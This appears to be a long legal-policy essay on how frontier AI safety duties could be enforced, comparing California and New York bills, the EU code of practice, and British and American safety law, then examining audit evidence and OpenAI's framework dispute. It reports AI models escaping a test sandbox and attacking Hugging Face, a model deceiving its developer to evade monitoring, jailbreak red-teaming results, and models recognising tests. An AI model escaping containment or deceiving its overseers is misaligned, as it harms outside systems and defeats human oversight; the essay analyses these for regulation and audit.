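The February version was more precise. It treated a risk as reasonably foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or one of several expert bodies, had identified it by the time of release. A developer could have applied that test without guessing what a jury would think. But the other developer did not need to have published its finding, so a company could have been responsible for a danger that only its rival knew about.

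SB 1047 would have reduced much of the uncertainty about reasonable care by making each developer write a protocol that set out what it considered careful, in terms specific enough for a third party to check. A developer's staff would have known what to do from day to day, but not whether a court would later find the protocol good enough. Any company covered by negligence law faces the same uncertainty. Since the bill's defeat, developers still owe the vague duty of care, but they lack the bill's list of factors for judging it, and the state lacks the power the bill would have given it to enforce the duty before anyone is hurt.

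### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected mainly to which models it covered. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed.

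None of these objections concerns the standard of reasonable care. The objection about smaller models identifies a real gap, but closing it would have required a wider bill that covered the startups Andreessen Horowitz was trying to protect. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the same threshold of computing power, so he could evidently accept a focus on large models when the duties were lighter.

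Opposition within his own party may also have influenced him. In August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) had written to the speaker of the California Assembly that the amended bill still had "substantial problems".

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener also wrote SB 53, and Anthropic (2025) endorsed it after considering the lessons of SB 1047. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model above the threshold and, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

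Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to subjects including recognising dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, protecting model weights, and managing catastrophic risk from models used only inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

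SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about compliance with the framework, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

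The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024 in place of SB 1047's 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
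- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The list is narrow enough to have missed the Hugging Face intrusion.

SB 53 avoids most of the argument over vagueness because each developer writes its own obligations, but this gives developers a reason to promise little. Anthropic had warned in its August 2024 letter that transparency alone would let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. It wanted lawmakers to add a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes or regulation through insurance, but SB 53 added neither.

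New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it banned them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments deleted the ban on unreasonably risky releases and replaced the original duties with a requirement to publish a framework modelled on SB 53's. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.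 Summaries of the RAISE Act written in 2025 often describe the deleted ban, so a compliance officer should work from the amended text.

### Risk acceptance in the EU code of practice

The EU AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks, whatever they promise in their own policies. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that gives providers one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it meets the Act's requirements by other adequate means.

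The code's safety chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, a signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, normally by defining measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also explain why keeping to these criteria would make the risk acceptable.

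The signatory must add a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. Suppose its highest acceptable tier for cyberattacks ends when a model can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. If its evaluators think a skilled attacker could get a score 15 percentage points higher than theirs, the signatory should treat a test score of 35% as reaching the limit.

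A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take appropriate steps, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. It must also give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold. After release, an auditor can check whether any of those conditions have occurred.

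Like SB 1047, the code has developers write their own criteria and lets someone else reject them. "Acceptable" is no more exact than "reasonable", and the code sets no maximum probability of disaster. But signatories must commit to a measurable limit before they see the test results, which makes it harder to find reasons afterwards for releasing a model that did badly.

### A weak plan, faithfully followed

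A hypothetical case shows how these laws differ. A developer's entire plan for managing cyberattack risk is to run a single in-house test before each release and withhold a model only if it completes all ten stages of an attack unaided. Its published framework covers each subject on the statutory list in a sentence or two. The next model completes nine stages, and the developer releases it without further safeguards, as the plan allows. Rival developers add safeguards once a model completes four stages.

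Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have proved a breach by showing that a developer's protocol was inadequate, that the developer had omitted appropriate safeguards, or that the release probably created an unreasonable risk. An unfavorable comparison with rivals would have been strong evidence of carelessness.

SB 53 probably gives the attorney general no case against a developer whose safety plan is weak but honestly described. The attorney general could argue that a framework must contain real safeguards, since the law requires it to describe how the developer applies them and how it incorporates recognised standards and best practices. That argument would be stronger against a framework that omitted a required subject than against one that covered it badly, because the law requires developers to describe their approach but sets no minimum quality for it.

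In the EU, the developer would probably be in breach. A limit at ten stages leaves no safety margin, and the developer could hardly justify the remaining risk as acceptable. Even if the developer had never signed the code, the Commission could find that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk as the Act requires.

| Text | Is the developer in breach? | What could officials do before any harm? |
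|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Yes | Seek an injunction; seek penalties only for an imminent threat |
| Anthropic's July 2024 proposal (partly adopted) | Not before a catastrophe; it could be liable afterwards | Act only against an imminent catastrophic risk |
| SB 53 (in force) | Probably not | Little, if the framework is complete and honest |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Yes | Seek penalties or an injunction |
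| RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | Probably not | Little, if the framework is complete and honest |
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Probably | Demand safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the developer |

In California and New York, a victim of the attack could still sue the developer for negligence and use its published framework to show how little it had planned to do. California would have no comparable claim under SB 53 until legislators set a minimum standard. The state-set baseline that the California agencies recommended in November 2026 would provide that standard if developers had to meet it as well as publish a plan.

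## How other industries enforce open-ended safety duties

Like frontier AI law, older laws in other fields demand safety without listing what to do. British employers, American employers and American companies that hold personal data have long had duties as open-ended as reasonable care. Prosecutors, agencies and judges have had to settle who has to prove what, where a company can find guidance, and what a court can order a careless company to do.

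### Britain's "reasonably practicable"

British law requires employers to protect their workers, and other people their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase is older than the 1974 act that now contains it, and its meaning comes mainly from a 1949 case in which a widow named Edwards sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine's owner to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road (a passage miners walked along). According to CASCAIDr's case summary, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), an owner that failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

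In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "in money, time or trouble". The owner had to show a "gross disproportion" between them; a sacrifice somewhat larger than the risk wasn't enough.

Parliament also put part of the burden of proof on the defendant in criminal cases. The prosecution must first prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company exposed someone to a real risk, but it need not show that anyone was hurt. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the company must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.

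In 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, replied that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). A company that did so therefore only has to produce reasoning it already has. However, a court can convict a company that may have done enough but can't prove it. In 2002 the Court of Appeal nevertheless rejected a claim that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence.

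A conviction can bring an unlimited fine and, since a 2008 statute, up to two years in prison for an individual. Inspectors can also act before anyone is hurt by setting a deadline for an improvement or stopping a dangerous activity at once. The act's general duties don't give injured people a right to sue, as the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* explains, so they generally have to claim in negligence.

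When the act became law, more than 650 people a year died at work in Britain, and Elliott and Appleby put the later figure below 200. They credit the act with much of the fall but say other trends may have contributed. Britain also closed most of its mines and heavy industry in those decades, so the fall is weak evidence that this form of duty works.

### Tolerable risk and the safety case

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the act, has put numbers on the duty. They go back to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose 1986 report recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to other industries by dividing risks into three bands:

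- **Unacceptable:** a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The company must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.
- **Tolerable:** anything between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels, provided the company has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, or "ALARP".
- **Broadly acceptable:** a yearly chance below about 1 in a million. Following established good practice is normally enough.

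HSE still describes this as the approach its inspectors use, but it treats good practice as the minimum, whatever a company's own risk estimate shows. A chemical plant, for example, must still fit a standard relief valve even if its engineers have calculated that an explosion is unlikely.

A company's risk assessment matters most at sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Their operators must send the regulator a safety report. This is a form of safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a particular site is safe enough to run. The operator identifies the possible major accidents, picks a representative set, estimates how likely each one is and how many people it would kill, and describes the measures against it. If those measures are seriously deficient, the authorities must prohibit the site from operating.

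HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors how to judge these reports under COMAH, the regulations on major accident hazards. It reduced the operator's argument to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator has to list further measures systematically, then adopt each sensible one unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI auditor could ask both questions without any new law.

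A safety case can still become a paper exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed that a plane with a long record of service was safe anyway. A safety case for an AI model deserves the same suspicion if the release date was set before its writers started work.

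### A safeguard that costs three times what it saves

Suppose a safeguard costs an AI developer $60 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $20 million in expected harm a year, a third of its cost. Under Learned Hand's test, omitting a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, so omitting this safeguard isn't negligent.

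Under gross disproportion, the answer depends on how large a ratio of cost to benefit counts as "gross". In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE assumed that the limit was at least 1 and rose with the level of risk. It mentioned a suggested maximum of 10 but said it was still unclear how the limit should rise. Inspectors could also raise the limit where a hospital or many children were nearby. The limits of 2 and 5 in the table are illustrative points within that range.

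| Test | What someone must prove | Is the safeguard required? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand's test | The victim: that it would save more than $60 million | No |
| Gross disproportion, limit of 2 (lower risk) | The developer: that it would save less than $30 million | No |
| Gross disproportion, limit of 5 | The developer: that it would save less than $12 million | Yes |
| Gross disproportion, limit of 10 (near the unacceptable level) | The developer: that it would save less than $6 million | Yes |

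The difference grows when the evidence is poor. If experts can say only that the saving is between $6 million and $60 million, the victim can't prove negligence, and a developer facing a limit of 10 can't prove its defence. The developer therefore wins under the negligence rule but loses under the other.

The best argument for requiring a company to spend more on a safeguard than it is expected to save is that the company estimates the savings itself and has a reason to make the estimates low. This applies strongly to AI developers, whose estimates few outsiders can check. The extra spending still looks wasteful, because the same money might save more lives elsewhere. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so a limit of 10 times the expected savings could require a company to spend £16.5 million per death avoided.

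Unlike Hand's test, Asquith's counts only the owner's sacrifice, not losses to anyone else, such as researchers whose work an AI filter blocks. An AI statute that adopted gross disproportion should therefore specify whether such losses count against a safety measure. They should count, but they should be weighed one for one against the measure's benefit. The margin exists to correct a company's bias about its own costs and risks, and multiplying the benefit by ten before weighing it against other people's losses could justify a filter that does more harm than good.

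### The general duty clause and SeaWorld

American law gives employers a general duty as well, but the government has to prove the breach. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires a workplace "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause covers dangers for which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has written no specific standard. In the D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), the appeals court listed four things the government must establish:

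1. An activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause, or did cause, death or serious physical harm.
4. A feasible way existed to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

On 24 February 2010, during a show at SeaWorld's park in Orlando, a killer whale named Tilikum pulled trainer Dawn Brancheau from a platform just below the water into the pool and drowned her. OSHA had no standard for working with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause, proposed a $70,000 penalty, and suggested keeping trainers behind barriers or at a distance.

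SeaWorld contested the second and fourth elements. It argued that its training of whales and staff already controlled the risk, so no recognised hazard remained. The court disagreed, citing SeaWorld's own records. Tilikum had killed a trainer at another park in 1991, and SeaWorld made guests stand five feet back from his pool walls. Its managers had repeatedly warned staff that the whales were unpredictable. In several incidents, the whales had shown none of the warning signs trainers were supposed to watch for, or had ignored emergency signals.

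The government also has to show that an employer's existing precautions are inadequate. In an earlier case against the Postal Service, it wanted letter carriers to wear brighter reflective clothing but couldn't show that cars had hit carriers because their existing clothing was too dim, or that the new clothing would have helped. An AI regulator with the same burden would need evidence that a developer's current monitor misses attacks and that the proposed one would catch them.

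Feasibility was easy to prove because SeaWorld had already separated trainers from Tilikum after the death and stopped all shows in deep water. SeaWorld never argued that doing the same with its other whales would cost too much. The court also rejected SeaWorld's argument that it lacked fair notice, because the company could have anticipated measures it had used after earlier incidents.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented. He asked who should decide that a risk is too high for willing participants, and saw no principled line between a whale show and professional football or stock car racing. The majority answered that Congress had already decided to protect employees, and that adding barriers would not stop the event from being a whale show. In July 2025 the Labor Department proposed to adopt much of Kavanaugh's position by exempting risks inherent in certain professional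 activities, such as live entertainment. An AI developer might similarly argue that some danger is inherent in building powerful models, but the argument is weaker there because most of the people at risk are outsiders who never agreed to take the risk.

The case ended with a $7,000 fine, because the judge who first heard it found the violation serious but not wilful. The order to keep trainers and whales apart during shows mattered far more than the fine. The clause's main limitation for frontier AI is that it protects only employees. A developer whose agent attacked a hospital would not breach the clause, however well the developer recognised the danger.

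### Wyndham and "reasonable" data security

When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, it chose not to list unfair business practices in the law. A Senate committee reasoned that if the law listed 20 of them, companies could invent others. Since 2005 the FTC has used its power over unfair practices against companies with poor data security, although it has no general rule defining good security. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC must prove that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

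Most companies settle with the FTC, but the hotel group Wyndham fought its case. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009, took payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, and ran up at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had let hotels store card numbers in readable text, and that the username and password for one hotel's system were both "micros", the name of the software's maker. Wyndham replied that nobody had told it which security measures the law required.

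The Third Circuit's *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015) rejected the company's defence that it lacked fair notice. Courts sometimes require an agency to make its interpretation of a law ascertainable before it penalises anyone. But Wyndham had argued that the FTC had no interpretation worth deferring to and that the judges should read the statute for themselves. It was therefore entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant, and it had that notice if it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so more companies may now be held to the same standard.

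The FTC's informal guidance helped its case. In a 2007 guidebook, it had recommended firewalls, strong passwords and encryption, without saying that the law required any of them. It had also published a complaint against a payment processor, CardSystems Solutions, that closely matched the allegations against Wyndham. The judges found its settlements less helpful, since companies settled without admitting liability and the terms gave little indication of what the law required of others. They also doubted that companies in 2008 knew they should read FTC complaints, and the FTC's lawyer couldn't name an occasion when the agency had told them to.

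Wyndham's claim that it lacked fair notice was weak because, according to the FTC, it had no firewall at critical points, rather than a poor one. The claim was even harder to sustain after the second attack. An AI developer that ran no tests for biological risk would have a similarly weak claim under a reasonable-care statute. A developer that ran fewer tests than a regulator thought necessary would have a stronger one, though the court warned that companies aren't entitled to a law precise enough to eliminate every close call.

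The court never decided whether Wyndham's security was unfair, because the company settled that December. The settlement the FTC (2015) announced included no fine, but its terms last 20 years. Wyndham must maintain a security programme and pass a yearly audit against the payment card industry's data security standard. If it gets the required certificates without misleading the auditor, it counts as complying with the programme requirement.

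### LabMD and the order nobody could enforce

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested samples for cancer. Around 2005, someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on its billing manager's computer, against company policy, and exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The security firm Tiversa downloaded the file in 2008. Tiversa tried to sell LabMD its services by falsely claiming that the file was spreading across the network, and gave the file to the FTC after LabMD refused.

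An administrative judge dismissed the FTC's case because the agency hadn't proved that the exposure had caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury. The FTC's commissioners, who hear appeals from such judges, reversed the decision in 2016. They ordered LabMD, which had stopped operating by then, to establish a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

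In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the Commission's order. The court assumed for the sake of argument that negligent data security could be an unfair practice, but objected that the order required LabMD to meet an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness" without prohibiting any specific conduct.

The appeals court in LabMD v. FTC imagined the FTC returning to court to complain that LabMD's new data-security programme lacked some feature, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The FTC must prove a violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil cases, and nothing in the order shows which expert is right. If the judge orders x anyway, the FTC can come back for y and then z, and the court would end up managing LabMD's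 business.

Juries choose between experts on reasonable care every day, but a negligence verdict compensates a victim. An order threatens punishment for disobedience, in this case up to $41,484 per violation or per day, and a company facing that penalty needs to know what it has been told to do. The judges suggested an order that would have worked: make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs.

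Lawyers disagreed about how much damage the ruling had done. A note from the law firm Debevoise, *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018), warned that most of the FTC's existing data security settlements contained similar language, so companies might challenge them too. The privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog (2018) called the opinion narrow and "far from crippling". The legal blog Inside Privacy pointed out that the judges hadn't discussed "fencing-in", a doctrine the FTC has long used to justify broad orders.

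Solove and Hartzog were closer to right. The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and it left intact the FTC's power to bring data security cases. The agency responded with more specific orders that required, for example, yearly staff training and encryption. The Wyndham settlement had already avoided much of the difficulty by tying compliance to an outside standard that an auditor can check the company against.

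### What an AI statute could borrow

Legislators choose who bears the burden of proof, and the choice matters most where evidence is thin. There is good reason to place the burden on the developer, which knows what its tests found and what each safeguard would cost. But a developer can't easily prove that no further safeguard was worth adding. A fair division would require the regulator to name a specific measure and show that it is technically feasible, as OSHA must. The developer would then have to adopt the measure or prove that its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, as a British company must.

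American legislators should confine any rule that makes defendants prove their care to civil cases, because the Constitution generally requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime. The Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft moves toward the British approach by making developers prove their care on request, but it would still need to specify who wins when the evidence is inconclusive.

Britain also has a useful way to give guidance legal weight. If a company does not follow a relevant code of practice that HSE has approved, a criminal court treats a breach of the legal duty as proved unless the company shows that it complied in some other way. A developer could follow an approved AI code instead of guessing what a jury will think, or use a better method if it had one. The code might require that the staff on duty be able to revoke every agent's credentials.

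An AI code needs authors who don't work for AI developers, because developers would be writing rules for themselves about disasters that would mostly harm others. The card companies that wrote the standard in Wyndham's settlement had a strong interest in preventing fraud at hotels they didn't own. HSE treats good practice as something that keeps improving, and a code for frontier models would need revising far more often than one for chemical plants.

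After *LabMD*, a statute can keep a broad duty but should direct courts and agencies to issue specific orders. An order to "take reasonable care to control your agents" would leave two experts arguing over what it requires. A judge could enforce an order such as "Within 30 days, ensure that a confirmed alert cuts off an agent's credentials within two minutes, and demonstrate it every month to an auditor the state has approved." Such specific orders go out of date quickly, so they should either refer to a code that someone keeps current or expire after a year or two unless the regulator renews them.

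### Duties that depend on accident data

HSE's numerical limits are the hardest part of its approach to apply to AI. Engineers can estimate how often a chlorine tank will leak because thousands of similar tanks have operated for decades. Even so, HSE warned its inspectors that its tools for estimating the risk of multiple deaths gave only a rough indication. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. If credible estimates of a model's risk differ by a factor of a thousand, the model could be broadly acceptable on one estimate and close to unacceptable on another. The permitted ratio of cost to benefit would also depend on which estimate was used.

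Limits on individual risk would also miss the main danger. Suppose a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people at random in Britain, which has about 69 million inhabitants. Each person's yearly risk would be

(1 / 10,000) × (1,000 / 69,000,000) ≈ 1 in 690 million

which is far inside the broadly acceptable band. HSE has a separate criterion for large accidents, under which a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 of killing 50 or more people is intolerable. Its COMAH guidance extended the criterion in proportion, so the limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 100,000, and the model would exceed it tenfold. But the same guidance said that HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reductions on societal grounds alone. An AI regulator that copied British practice too closely could find the model intolerable and have no policy for acting on it.

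The American duties rely on past incidents differently. SeaWorld's records showed that it recognised the hazard and that its precautions failed, and Wyndham had been hacked twice before the attack that made its position indefensible. A regulator trying to prevent the first AI catastrophe will have no such history, but it can use failed tests and near misses, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, provided the statute counts them as evidence that a developer recognised a danger.

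The minimum of good practice and HSE's two questions depend much less on accident data. A developer can list further measures it could take, and explain why it hasn't taken them, without knowing whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. If its only explanation is a risk estimate that nobody can check, the regulator should be free to reject it.

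## Gathering and weighing evidence of care

An auditor can check a developer's explanations only against records, and the developer writes most of those itself. A record deserves more trust if its author wrote it before knowing the outcome, and more still if it was awkward for the author to write. An engineer's message warning a week before launch that a monitor is broken therefore deserves more trust than a compliance summary that lawyers prepare after an attack. Auditors should ask for originals with dates and edit histories, because the final version may omit objections that appeared in the first draft.

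### What each record can show

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead | What would corroborate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | What the developer considered careful, and when | Vague promises are easy to keep, and a new version may drop awkward ones | Every past version; proof that staff followed it for a particular release |
| Risk assessment | Which dangers the developer knew about | It may depend on an assumption nobody tested | The test behind each main assumption; drafts and dissents |
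| Test results | What a model did under stated conditions | The testers may lack skill, or the model may recognise the test | Repeat tests by outsiders; records of real use |
| Decision to proceed despite a warning | Whether managers weighed the warning | They may have written the reasons afterwards | Messages from the time; proof that promised repairs happened |
| Shutdown drills | How fast a stop works | The company may have chosen an easy case | An outside witness; cloud companies' usage records |
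| Incident log | What went wrong and how staff responded | A short log may mean poor monitoring | Reports from victims and partners |
| Staff reports | What people close to the work knew | Silence may mean fear, and a complaint may reflect a grudge | Documents from the time; separate interviews |
| Outside audit | What an outsider found | The scope may be narrow, or the auditor lenient | The contract; a list of what the auditor asked for and didn't get |

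When OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills in July 2026, it switched off their safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. A multistate letter from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complains that the company failed to confirm that the environment was isolated. The models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched software from outside, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Ordinary checks might well have missed that flaw, so the escape alone doesn't prove carelessness. An auditor should find out whether skilled people had tried to break out of the environment before OpenAI put its best hacking models inside it.

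The number of hours spent on testing is a poor measure of its quality. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, describes 1,375 hours of expert attempts to find universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat a safeguard across many different requests. The testers found six complete ones, or about one every 229 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, needed about 10 hours to develop one that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries at each. The two exercises weren't identical, but OpenAI noticed that its more skilled teams succeeded faster, while less skilled teams spent longer and reported nothing. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by hiring less skilled testers.

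Missing results matter too. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark because of technical problems. The gap made little difference here because the model scored 90% and OpenAI treated it as dangerous anyway, but six missing tests could change the conclusion in a closer case.

OpenAI judged that the six jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release. In its one-sentence published explanation, it cited the nature of the jailbreaks and the depth of its other safeguards, and promised fixes. The decision may have been sound, but an auditor would need the internal record to tell, including the consequences of a week's delay and when the fixes arrived. It also helps to count how many warnings staff raised and how many delayed a release. If staff raised 40 serious warnings in two years and none delayed a release, either the warnings were poor or managers weren't listening,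 and reading a random sample of the warnings should show which.

A short incident log can mean that a developer had few incidents, or that it failed to notice or disclose them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own test. KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have disclosed containment failures, which doesn't mean the others have had none. An auditor who judged care by counting disclosures would rank these two companies last, even though they have been the most open about their failures.

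Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by comparing two catches, and an auditor can estimate missed incidents the same way. Suppose a developer's monitor found 40 incidents last year, staff and customers reported 20, and 8 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 8 of the 20 that people reported, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all incidents, there were about

40 / 0.4 = 100

of them, yet the two lists together contain only 52. The estimate assumes that the monitor and the people find incidents independently. If both tend to find the same obvious ones, the real total is higher.

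### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex led to an early dispute over SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical levels of dangerous capability and lists safeguards for each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Within a week of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had skipped one of the safeguards for that level and therefore broken the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

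The safeguard protects against a misaligned model, meaning one that deceives or works against its developer. The framework's table requires it "for large-scale internal deployment" of a High cybersecurity model and adds no other condition. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguard only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction. The framework mentions that combination, with the words "in conjunction with", but in the neighbouring column, which explains the risk.

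OpenAI's reading has some support. The risk column gives the purpose of the safeguard, and a separate table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability of any kind. That entry would be partly redundant if High cybersecurity were enough by itself. The ambiguity also predates the accusation. When the framework came out in April 2025, an outside critic wondered in a footnote to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* whether the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy.

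The Midas Project still has the better reading. The column listing what OpenAI must do contains no condition about autonomy. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims the company can make to show that a model is safe from misalignment. So a developer that believes its model lacks autonomy is meant to argue this in a safeguards report rather than skip the report. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

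Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitute measures and expert judgment. American government testers saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours, according to the same card. An auditor would want to know whether OpenAI's advisers considered this observation, although persistence doesn't by itself show that the model could carry out an attack unaided. OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two capabilities in opposite ways. It classed the model as High for cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that capability out, but treated the model as lacking autonomy because its tests hadn't shown any.

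There is less room to dispute whether the safeguard was in place. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this monitoring would be inadequate for a safeguards report on internal use. If the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI comes close to admitting the breach in its own document.

A company can misread its own rules in good faith, so an auditor should also ask why it hadn't resolved the confusion before release. OpenAI wrote in February that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, ten months after AI Lab Watch had pointed out the ambiguity. The previous November, in the system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, OpenAI had predicted that its models would cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future. A careful developer that expects to reach a threshold soon works out what the threshold requires and corrects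 any unclear wording beforehand. This criticism is stronger than the allegation of a breach because it applies whichever reading of the wording is correct.

The accusers weren't neutral. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, had both criticised OpenAI's treatment of its opponents months earlier, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). That matters little here because anyone can check their claim against the published text, though it would matter more if they had relied on private conversations.

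California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the question soon came up again. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly worked by themselves for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes other experts as saying that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development. One way to reach that level requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", a phrase Johnston acknowledged was open to dispute. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began another version of the framework.

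A company that writes its own standard is also the first to interpret it, and it does so when one interpretation would delay a product. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and legislators could apply the same principle to safety frameworks.

But doing so would give developers another reason to promise less. The dispute arose only because OpenAI had tied a particular safeguard to a particular level. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It defines three tiers of risk but doesn't tie any particular safeguard to them. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and won't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but it could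 argue that SB 53 no longer makes the older document's specific promises binding. The new framework is better in one respect, because it requires OpenAI to write down why it accepts a risk and what would undermine that judgment. An auditor should compare successive versions line by line and ask why each missing promise was removed.

### When the model recognises the test

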